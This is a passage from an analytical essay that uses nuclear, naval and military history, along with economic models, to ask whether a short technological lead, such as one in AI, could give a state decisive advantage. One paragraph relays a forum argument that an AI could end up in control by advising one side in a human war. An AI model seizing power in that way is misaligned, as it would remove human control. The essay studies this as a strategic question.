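The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima only 21 days after the first test, and another on Nagasaki three days later. Bomber crews had been training since late 1944, and the makers of the Hiroshima bomb trusted its simple design without a full test. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union had also declared war on Japan the week of the bombings and Japan had already lost most of its navy and merchant fleet.

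A war against the Soviet Union would have needed far more than two bombs. The table gives stockpile figures from Scott Sigmund Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, along with a note on the state of the forces that would have used the bombs.

| Year | Bombs | State of the force |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | The wartime assembly teams began returning to civilian life |
| 1946 | 11 | The army air forces set up Strategic Air Command in March |
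| 1947 | 32 | The army formed its first new assembly team in August |
| 1948 | 110 | In January, 32 bombers could carry the bomb and six crews were qualified |
| 1949 | 235 | By December, 521 aircraft could carry it |
| 1950 | 369 | The Korean War began, and the defence budget then nearly quadrupled |

Other counts are lower. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none completely assembled, and in June 1948 it held parts for about 50. These lower counts probably better reflect what the United States could have used at short notice. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

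A trained team needed two days to assemble one bomb. By March 1948 the army had three new teams, so if each built one bomb at a time, they would have needed about a month to assemble 50. Transport aircraft would first have had to fly the parts and the teams to bases overseas. Up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for bombers to make the return trip, so some crews would have flown one-way missions.

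American bomber crews also had trouble finding their targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his crews to practise attacking an air base near Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. He gave them maps from 1938, which were still better than their maps of the Soviet Union. They made 303 simulated attacks and missed by an average of 10,000 feet (about three kilometres), which would have left the base undamaged.

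Part of the delay was a choice. In the official history *Building a strategic air force*, Moody (1995) dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than halfway through the monopoly. He attributes the timing to the slow reorganisation of the armed forces after the war. Tight budgets then held the new force back.

### What the planners expected the bombs to do

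In July 1947, American planners proposed dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow. They expected to kill or injure about a million people and thought the damage might persuade the Soviet government to ask for peace. They also assumed the United States had 100 to 200 bombs, several times the real number. By January 1949 the plan had grown to 133 bombs on 70 cities.

A committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon then studied what such an offensive would achieve. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight, and warned that it might even unite people behind their government. It estimated 2.7 million deaths. The committee saw speed as the main benefit, since nothing else could damage the Soviet war economy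 so quickly.

Bombing cities also wouldn't have stopped the Soviet army in time. Even if bombs had destroyed the tank factories in the Urals in the first week of the war, the tanks already built could still have reached the Rhine. Planners thought the army could overrun most of western Europe in about 45 days, and in 1947 the United States had only one division there.

These plans allow a rough estimate of the fielding time. If 133 bombs were enough, the United States had them during 1949, only months before the Soviet test. If it needed 400, the number American Diplomacy estimates for defeating the Soviet Union, it did not have them until after 1950. The fielding time therefore took up nearly all of the lead or exceeded it. The window of advantage lasted a little longer than the lead, because the Soviet Union also needed time to build a stockpile.

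### The Berlin blockade

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, the American, British and French part of a city deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. More than two million people lived there. The United States had held its atomic monopoly for nearly three years, but it did not deter Stalin from starting the blockade.

The American government hinted at atomic war but did not prepare for it. In July it sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, and many people assumed they carried atomic bombs. None of them could, because all the bombers modified to carry atomic bombs belonged to a single group in New Mexico. That same month Truman refused to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. He also rejected a proposal by the American commander in Germany to send an armed convoy by road to Berlin.

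The Western allies flew in food and coal instead, and Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 without getting what he wanted. The airlift and a counter-blockade that cut off Western goods to eastern Germany explain most of this result. The bomb may have helped keep the crisis from turning into a war, since Soviet fighters harassed the transport aircraft but didn't shoot them down. But fear of a conventional war with the United States could have had the same effect. Moody notes that intelligence analysts often doubted that Stalin wanted a war at all, so the peace of those years is weak evidence that the bomb deterred one.

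The United States gained little from the monopoly elsewhere. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia. American protection did make western European governments more willing to resist Soviet pressure, and in April 1949 ten of them joined the United States and Canada in founding NATO. The alliance shifted the balance of power in America's favor, but it depended on American money and troops as well as the bomb.

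### Who wanted to use the monopoly

Several prominent people thought the United States should act before its lead ran out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany before it had its own atomic bomb, and destroy its cities if it refused.

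Some American officers favoured striking first. Gentile quotes a report on the bombing of Japan in which General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy the United States, so attacking that force first would be self-defence. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war that relied heavily on atomic weapons. After the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, an evaluation board concluded that, in general, only offensive measures would work as a defence. The heads of the armed forces sent the board's report to Truman with the passages on striking first in brackets, so that he could consider them himself.

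Truman rejected preventive war and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 Anderson recommended it in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the speech.

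Gentile gives two main reasons why preventive war never became policy. Most Americans believed that their country should not strike first, and nobody could say exactly what would justify an attack. Hostile speeches hardly seemed enough, and by the time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, it might be able to use one. The military objections were at least as serious, since the Soviet Union would probably have responded to an American attack by occupying western Europe.

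American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. In March 1948 their intelligence committee estimated that the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by 1953, and by 1950 at the earliest. In the bargaining models, the leading state is most tempted to attack just before its advantage ends, but the Americans didn't know when theirs would end. Anderson's interview and Matthews's speech came a year after the monopoly was over.

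### Restraint or weakness?

One reader of Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom thought the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more bombs before the Soviets recovered, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, land and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have led it to send its troops across the rest of Europe.

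For the early years, the second reader has the better argument. The United States had only about a dozen bombs at the end of 1946 and couldn't replace them quickly, partly because technical trouble threatened to close one of the reactors that made their plutonium. An ultimatum that year would have been largely a bluff. It might still have worked, since the size of the stockpile was secret, but Soviet spies had penetrated the project and Stalin had a good idea of how hard the bombs were to make.

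The case that the United States showed restraint is much stronger for 1949. By then it had well over 100 bombs and was adding more every month, while the Soviet Union couldn't strike back at American cities. Truman could also have had this force earlier if he had wanted it, so on this reading the small early arsenal was a result of restraint. A government bent on domination would have kept its assembly teams together in 1945 and spent heavily on reactors and bombers, and might have had hundreds of bombs by 1948.

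Even a ruthless government that planned from the start to exploit the monopoly would have needed a political result that lasted. To keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb later, it would have had to find and destroy every important laboratory and reactor in a country it could barely map, then inspect or occupy that country for years. Four years might have been enough for such a government. Nobody delivered an ultimatum, so this can't be settled, but either way the monopoly would have had to last for years to be of any use.

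A discussion of takeoff speeds on an online forum pointed out that the bomb is a weaker precedent for AI because software is easy to copy. Easy copying eliminates production time, but not the other delays in this case, which came from untrained crews, unlocated targets and a president who didn't want the war.

### The hydrogen bomb

The United States gained a second lead over the Soviet Union on 1 November 1952, when it first tested a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. The test explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. How long this lead lasted depends on what counts as the same capability.

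| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a substantial share of fusion energy | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | United States, 9 months |
| Test of a full two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | United States, 3 years |
| Test drop of a two-stage bomb from an aircraft | 21 May 1956 | 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, 6 months |

The first American device used liquid fuel that had to stay extremely cold, which made it the size of a small building and too big for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet device of August 1953 was small enough to carry but got most of its energy from ordinary fission. The last row makes the Soviet Union look further ahead than it was. The United States had had hydrogen bombs that its aircraft could carry since 1954 but had not yet dropped one in a test.

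Neither country gained much politically from being first. By Gartner's count the United States already had 549 atomic bombs in 1951, and American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have between 45 and 90 by the middle of 1952. A state gains less from a bigger bomb than from its first, because the first can already destroy a city. Robert S. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, finds the same pattern in later American advances, from smaller warheads to more accurate missiles. The Soviet Union eventually matched each one, and he concludes that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

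### HMS Dreadnought

A new weapon can also reduce the value of the weapons its owner already has. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, which joined the fleet in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Britain built it in 14 months, partly by using gun turrets it had ordered for two other ships. Germany's first such ship entered service in October 1909, so Britain had one in service two years and ten months before Germany did.

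HMS Dreadnought made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain, which built it, had far more of those older ships than anyone else. Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that Britain had made its own fleet obsolete. Suppose a leader has 40 old ships and its rival has 20, and each new ship is worth three old ones. If both then build 12 new ships, the leader's fleet is worth 76 old ships and the rival's is worth 56. The leader's advantage has fallen from 2:1 to less than 1.4:1, even though it built the first new ship.

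Britain defended building *Dreadnought* by arguing that others would have built such ships anyway. The United States had authorised two in March 1905, and Japan had begun one that was meant to carry only heavy guns before work on *Dreadnought* started. Germany also had to widen the canal between its two coasts to let the larger ships through, and finished only in the summer of 1914. By then Britain had about 20 of the new battleships to Germany's 13. It owed this margin mainly to its shipyards and its willingness to keep paying for ships, since its lead of less than three years in the first ship would have disappeared if Germany had built at the same rate.

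For a country that is already the strongest, being first with a revolutionary weapon may be better than being second, but other countries might be slower to challenge its position if nobody built the weapon at all.

### The Gulf War of 1991

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's 100-hour ground victory over Iraq to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the longest modern lead in this section. He adds that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and that an attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender.

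The 100-hour ground war was a small part of the campaign against Iraq. The coalition first spent more than five months moving its forces to the Gulf and then bombed Iraq for over five weeks. Iraq could do little to disturb these preparations. A state with a lead of a few days would not have time for them.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputes that technology alone explains the result of the 1991 Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he starts from the coalition's loss rate of fewer than one death for every 3,000 soldiers. This was less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in 1967 and less than a twentieth of the German rate in the invasions of Poland and France. Earlier armies had also had better weapons or more skill than their opponents, so he looked for something that could explain such an extreme difference.

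His answer is that advanced technology and a large gap in skill multiplied each other's effects. Many Iraqi crews had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand couldn't stop a modern tank shell, and it showed the Americans where each tank was. Forward troops also failed to warn the main defences that an attack was coming. American tank crews had thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, so they could exploit these mistakes from too far away for the Iraqis to see them. On 26 February, at the Battle of 73 Easting, one American troop with nine tanks destroyed about 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes and lost none of its own.

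Biddle tested his explanation with a computer simulation of that battle. When the analysts took away the Americans' technological advantages, or corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, American losses rose sharply. His explanation also gets some support from the rest of the campaign, where US Marines attacked with tanks from the 1960s and thinly armoured vehicles and still had very low losses. That is hard to explain if the newest equipment was essential. But a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions. Many Iraqi units were also hungry and demoralised after weeks of bombing, so it is difficult to separate the effects of poor skill from those of low morale.

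If Biddle is right, a similar lead would achieve much less against an army that digs in properly and posts reliable sentries. A defender of Aschenbrenner's view could reply that superintelligent AI would give the leader skill as well as weapons, because it could plan better than any human staff. But the leader's soldiers or robots would still have to carry out those plans, and the rival might have capable AI planners too.

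Gubrud's objection that Iraq was no peer of the United States also matters for how long a lead can realistically be. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he wrote that the United States led its nearest rivals in industrial technology by a few years at most, and he doubted even that. The United States was decades ahead of Iraq but only slightly ahead of Japan and western Europe, so the same American army would have had a much smaller advantage against an equally rich opponent.

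### Mexico and Peru

In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader offered Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, since each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. The Spaniards had steel weapons, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, which their opponents lacked. The reader thought luck was an unlikely explanation because it happened twice.

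Others objected that the Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of local people who resented Aztec rule joined Cortés for the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521. The Aztecs had driven him out of the city the year before, and he recovered partly because more Spaniards had arrived. A smallpox epidemic then killed many of the defenders, including their new ruler. In Peru, disease had probably killed the Inca emperor several years before Pizarro's conquest began in 1532. The emperor's sons had fought a civil war over the succession, and Pizarro took the winner hostage.

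Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also find allies by advising one side in a human war, and end up in control. This is a fair defence of the Spanish precedent as an example of how a small group might gain power, but a much weaker defence of the claim that a short lead can be decisive. The Spaniards' advantages had built up over centuries, yet Cortés still needed two years to take the Aztec capital, and Inca rulers held out in the mountains until 1572.

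### Races against rivals who were far behind

Governments have also raced to close gaps that didn't exist. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. According to the US Department of Energy, Einstein believed the German government was supporting atomic research and urged the American government to do the same. Roosevelt at first worried about finding the money, but changed his mind the next day after talking with the adviser who had brought him the letter.

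The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split. But in 1942, when the main American effort was just beginning, the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. It expected the work to take three or four years and needed the materials and labour for other weapons. American investigators found convincing evidence that Germany was far behind in November 1944, more than two years later, and by then the project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb. Of the scientists who had joined because of that fear, only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left because of the new evidence.

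The "missile gap" was a larger mistake. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts could find only four Soviet missiles ready for use, against about 40 American ones. The United States had been building missiles to catch up with a country it already led, and its build-up created a real gap, with the Soviet Union behind.

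Intelligence estimates can also err in the other direction, as the estimate for the first Soviet bomb did by about four years. Errors of this size matter less when the true lead is long, but they make a very short lead impossible to recognise.

Suppose a government knows when it will reach a capability and has to estimate when its rival will. Its estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve. The table gives the chance that a government with a lead concludes that it is ahead. The typical error is the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of estimates miss by less than that.

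| Real lead | Typical error of one year | Typical error of one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50.1% | 51% |
| 1 month | 53% | 84% |
| 6 months | 69% | Almost certain |
| 2 years | 98% | Almost certain |

A government with a lead of one day can do little better than guess whether it is ahead, even if its spies can date the rival's progress to within a month. If two rivals are exactly level and make independent errors, there is a one in four chance that both believe they are behind. The chance is higher if officials prefer to plan for the worst. If each side has an 80 per cent chance of thinking itself behind, the chance that both do is 64 per cent.

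When a lead lasts for years, governments have time to discover that they have misjudged it. The United States took about four years to correct its belief in the missile gap, and nobody started a war over it during that time. If officials had believed that the Soviet advantage would become permanent within a day, they would have had to decide what to do before they had the reconnaissance photographs that showed their mistake.

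## Comparative studies: how fast rivals copy and whether moving first pays

Any single weapon or war may be exceptional, so some researchers have compared many technologies, armies or crises. Their samples are small and seldom random, but they are a better guide than famous cases to how long a lead usually lasts and how often being first helps.

### How long the second state takes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed when countries acquired six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The gaps between those dates are his rough estimates.

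| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
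| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The gaps average about 26 months, but three are four months or less and the other three are at least three years. Bostrom's description of a typical gap as a few months to a few years fits the table better than the average does.

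The shortest gap generously counts Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight in May 1961 as a match for Yuri Gagarin's in April, though only Gagarin reached orbit. The gap would be ten months if it ran until John Glenn became the first American in orbit in February 1962. The missile row measures when countries fielded missiles. A row for invention would put the Soviet Union first instead, because it made the first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957.

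Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and all six needed large factories or launch sites. Bostrom looked for a case closer to software and chose public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government cryptographers had the main ideas in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Their lead depended on secrecy, because the mathematics would have been easy to copy.

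A very short lead is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose two projects work independently and have the same expected finishing date, with a standard deviation of one year. They will finish 13 or 14 months apart on average, with about a 1 in 650 chance of finishing within a day of each other. Bostrom notes that extra competitors shorten the expected gap only slowly. With ten such projects, the first would finish six and a half months before the second on average, and with 100, more than four months before. Rivals that spy on each other don't work independently, so real gaps may be shorter.

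### How often progress jumps

A lead matters more when progress comes in jumps, because the follower then lacks a large advance. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for such jumps and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

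The researchers called a jump large if it was equal to at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break obvious. They found 88 jumps of ten years or more in 38 trends, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

Even that count probably overstates how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) began its search with about ninety suggestions, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, and mostly pursued the ones that looked discontinuous. The researchers treat their result as a loose upper bound. The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimated that about 4 technologies in 50 would show a large and robust jump, and a reply suggested that even this might be too high.

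Three of the ten events were military. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump that AI Impacts estimates equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first intercontinental missile cut the time needed to deliver a bomb from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile.

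These jumps had very different military value. The largest gave the United States a four-year lead, with the limited results described in the last section. The Paris Gun fired a small shell and could hit nothing smaller than a city. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Grace also argues that an observer could have predicted the missile jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and a rocket must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. A rival that sees a jump coming can start its own programme early, which shortens the lead.

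AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet won a contest in 2012. Neither trend covers the AI systems of the 2020s.

### Who can copy a new weapon

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed at which rivals copy an innovation depends on its financial cost and how much organisational change it requires. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. An innovation is expensive to adopt if each unit costs a lot or the technology has no commercial version. It is hard for an organisation to adopt if it changes what the force thinks its main task is, or threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

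| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Almost everyone adopts it, and the lead is short | New or flexible forces adopt it before established ones |
| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt it and stay ahead | Few states adopt it, and the lead can last longest |

The aircraft carrier belongs in the bottom right corner. Britain invented it in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot for their guns. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield and overtook Britain. Under the timing test, Britain led in inventing the carrier but lost the lead in fielding it.

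Horowitz's book rests mainly on four cases: aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, the battle fleets of the Dreadnought era and suicide terrorism. They are more useful for illustrating his theory than for testing it. It is also much easier to judge how disruptive an innovation was once we know which armies failed to adopt it.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improve many weapons without being weapons themselves. He expected the technology to spread quickly and first-mover advantages to be small if armies could use programs similar to those that companies sell. The leaders could stay ahead for longer if the most useful military programs came out of secret defence research or needed more computing power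 than most countries could afford. He didn't choose between these outcomes, and at the time no army had used AI in a way that he counted as a military innovation.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a country that steals the plans still lacks the experience and specialised industry needed to build them. They reject the common view that globalisation and hacking have made weapons easier to copy. By their figures, the American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of computer code, while the F-22 has 1.7 million.

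The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany matched HMS *Dreadnought* in less than three years. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's nearest equivalent, the J-20, followed in 2017 with weaker engines, even though China had hacked American defence companies extensively. Two cases can't establish a general trend, and China has since built the J-20 in large numbers. The evidence also covers copying rather than countermeasures. A rival that can't build an F-22 may still build a missile that destroys one on the runway, so a weapon's complexity can delay copies without delaying countermeasures.

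Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both sides of this argument pay too much attention to the first inventor. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies three industrial revolutions and argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the economy, more widely than their rivals did. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and Britain still had excellent scientists, but the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another.

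This took decades, so on Ding's account a lead of a few months in invention hardly matters. However, his evidence covers only three revolutions, and the outcome he explains is long-run economic growth. A country could come out ahead in growth over decades and still lose a war early in that period. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, similarly argues that a state that builds AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could fail if the AI cost more than other ways of doing the same job.

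The accounts disagree most over whether an inventor keeps its advantage. The Gillis expect the first state with a very complex weapon to stay ahead for years, while Ding expects the inventor of a general-purpose technology to lose its advantage if another country uses the technology better. Both can be right, because the Gillis are writing about single products, such as stealth fighters, and Ding about technologies, such as electricity, that go into thousands of products.

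AI software has some features of each. A trained model is a finished product that a thief can run, unlike a stolen drawing of a jet engine, so the obstacles to copying that the Gillis describe are weak. They matter again once the model is part of a larger weapon. An air force that steals a program for controlling drones still needs suitable drones, sensors and radio links, and people who can repair the program when it fails. Copying the file might take minutes, but acquiring everything else would take as long as Horowitz and Ding would expect for that country's military and economy.

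### When innovation makes an army worse

Kendrick Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that innovation can reduce a force's effectiveness, whereas most of this research assumes that a state benefits from adopting a new weapon early. He expects the harm when an army has too few resources for its commitments. It then gambles on a new capability and cuts older ones to fund it, before anyone knows whether the new one works.

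His main case is the British army between the world wars. Britain pioneered tank warfare, and some of its officers believed that tanks could win battles largely by themselves. The army neglected the difficult work of combining tanks with infantry and artillery. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British tanks repeatedly charged German anti-tank guns without enough support and suffered heavy losses.

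Kuo uses this case to show that the mechanism is possible, so the case can't show how often innovation backfires. Poor tanks and changes of command also contributed to the British defeats. Still, the risk he describes should be greatest when a government thinks it has only a short time to exploit a lead, because it would have to replace what works before it could test the replacement.

### Why economic leads erode, and what could stop them

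Economists usually expect a technological lead to shrink. Followers can imitate the leader without repeating its mistakes, investors move money to wherever it earns the most, and the leader's further improvements become harder to find. In a summary of his RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma gives Britain's early monopoly of industrial machinery and American dominance in semiconductors as examples of leads that shrank this way.

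Bostrom suggested that imitation might stop working if the follower fell too far behind, because the leader's discoveries might depend on machines or knowledge the follower didn't have. He compared the follower to a cyclist who drops too far back to shelter in another's slipstream.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, looks for the conditions under which an AI lead would keep growing. His model has two competing economies and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they own. The lead could feed itself in three ways:

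- Better AI speeds up research on the next AI, as in an intelligence explosion.
- Wide use of AI produces experience and data that improve it, which leads to wider use.
- AI raises the leader's income, which pays for more hardware and therefore more AI.

In the simplest version of the second route, where hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if:

learning from use × extra use from better AI > fading of the quality gap × fading of the use gap

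Suppose both gaps would shrink at 20 per cent a year on their own. The product of these two rates is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If each gap adds to the other at a yearly rate of 10 per cent of its own size, the product of the rates at which they add to each other is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. At 30 per cent the product is 0.09, so the lead grows, doubling about every seven years. That growth is eventually decisive but leaves rivals plenty of time to respond.

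Because nobody knows the real values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of three months to two years. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times its rival's within 20 years.

| Head start | When investment adjusts quickly | When investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
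| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A head start eight times as long makes an extreme gap more common, but far less than eight times as common. About a fifth of the runs returned to balance however long the head start was. In this model, the strength of the feedback therefore matters more than the length of the lead.

These percentages aren't real-world probabilities. Sytsma varied the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks on its own from −0.3 to +0.5 a year, with every value equally likely. Any positive value makes the lead grow, so five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 assumed an explosion. Nearly all of the other 82 got there through investment in hardware.

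Sytsma's equations give a rough idea of how much a lead of days would matter, although he didn't model one. With the strongest self-improvement and the largest initial advantage in his ranges, and no other feedbacks, a three-month head start puts the leader's AI 28 per cent ahead, and it becomes twice as good as the rival's about two years later. A one-day head start puts it only 0.3 per cent ahead, and it takes about 11 years to become twice as good as the rival's.

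Bostrom described how the gap could open faster. In his example, AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival began rapid self-improvement. A one-day lead would have this effect only if that final stage took less than a day.

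The model measures income and leaves out armies, alliances and third countries. It also assumes that AI's owners can keep it under control and that AI can replace human workers completely, although a version with imperfect replacement can still produce a lasting lead.

Sytsma also ran simulations in which the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed the leader's research once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. Acting earlier, when the gap was smaller, helped more than taking stronger measures later.

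### How often states attack before a window closes

In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded that states rarely attack a rival while they are stronger, even when they expect to be weaker later. Germany, for example, had an excellent chance to fight France in 1905, when France's ally Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolt. Germany stayed at peace then, but went to war in 1914, when Russia was recovering quickly.

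Lebow's later book, *Why Nations Fight* (2010), covers 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers, and identifies 107 motives for starting them. He classes 19 of the motives (18 per cent) as security and 62 (58 per cent) as the pursuit of standing. The count depends on his judgement of what leaders wanted, and a leader who fights for prestige may still choose the date because an advantage is about to end. A list of wars also leaves out the windows that closed peacefully, so it can't show how often states act on one.

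Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied a narrower question that is closer to the AI case. They collected data from 1941 to 2000 on states that attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies differed greatly, and if the target was highly autocratic.

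Few cases ended in an attack, and several of those attacks came during wars already under way. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and North Korea's in 1994, but attacked neither. The best-known attacks outside a continuing war are Israel's on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. After the 1981 attack, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret programme.

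Recent events make preventive attacks look less unusual. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. American estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, in a much wider campaign. These attacks still support Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings, because Iran fits all three of their conditions.

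None of these targets had nuclear weapons, so the attacks on them are a poor guide to what the United States or China would do to the other. The attackers also had years to prepare. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and Israel and the United States then had almost 23 years to study the programme, negotiate over it and rehearse an attack.

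## Laboratory experiments and simulated crises

The history of preventive war shows what leaders did, but not what they would have done if the coming shift in power had been smaller or if they could have relied on a promise. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition and keep the others the same. The players are usually students dividing small sums of money, so how often they attack can't be used to estimate how likely a government is to attack. Comparing two versions of a game is more useful because it shows which conditions make people more willing to attack.

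### Fighting before a rival grows stronger

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. One player offers the other a share of a resource worth one dollar. If the second player accepts, they split it and may go on to another period. If the second player refuses, each pays 20 cents and a lottery decides who gets the whole resource from then on. The second player has a 70 per cent chance of winning this lottery in the first period but only 30 per cent afterwards, so refusing the first offer is equivalent to a preventive war.

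Half the students played a long game, with a 70 per cent chance of another period after each one, and the other half played a short game, with a 30 per cent chance. In the two-period model described earlier, *e*, the share of the stakes that comes before the shift, is then 0.3 in the long game and 0.7 in the short one. The declining player's uncompensated loss is 0.19 in the long game and below zero in the short one. The theory therefore predicts that players will refuse every first offer in the long game and none in the short one.

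Once the students had some experience, they refused 63 per cent of first offers in the long game and 51 per cent in the short one. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The evidence is stronger for generous offers of 70 cents or more, of which they refused 61 per cent in the long game and 35 per cent in the short one. Low offers explain some of the fighting in the short game, where players offered 63 cents on average but the theory predicts 73.

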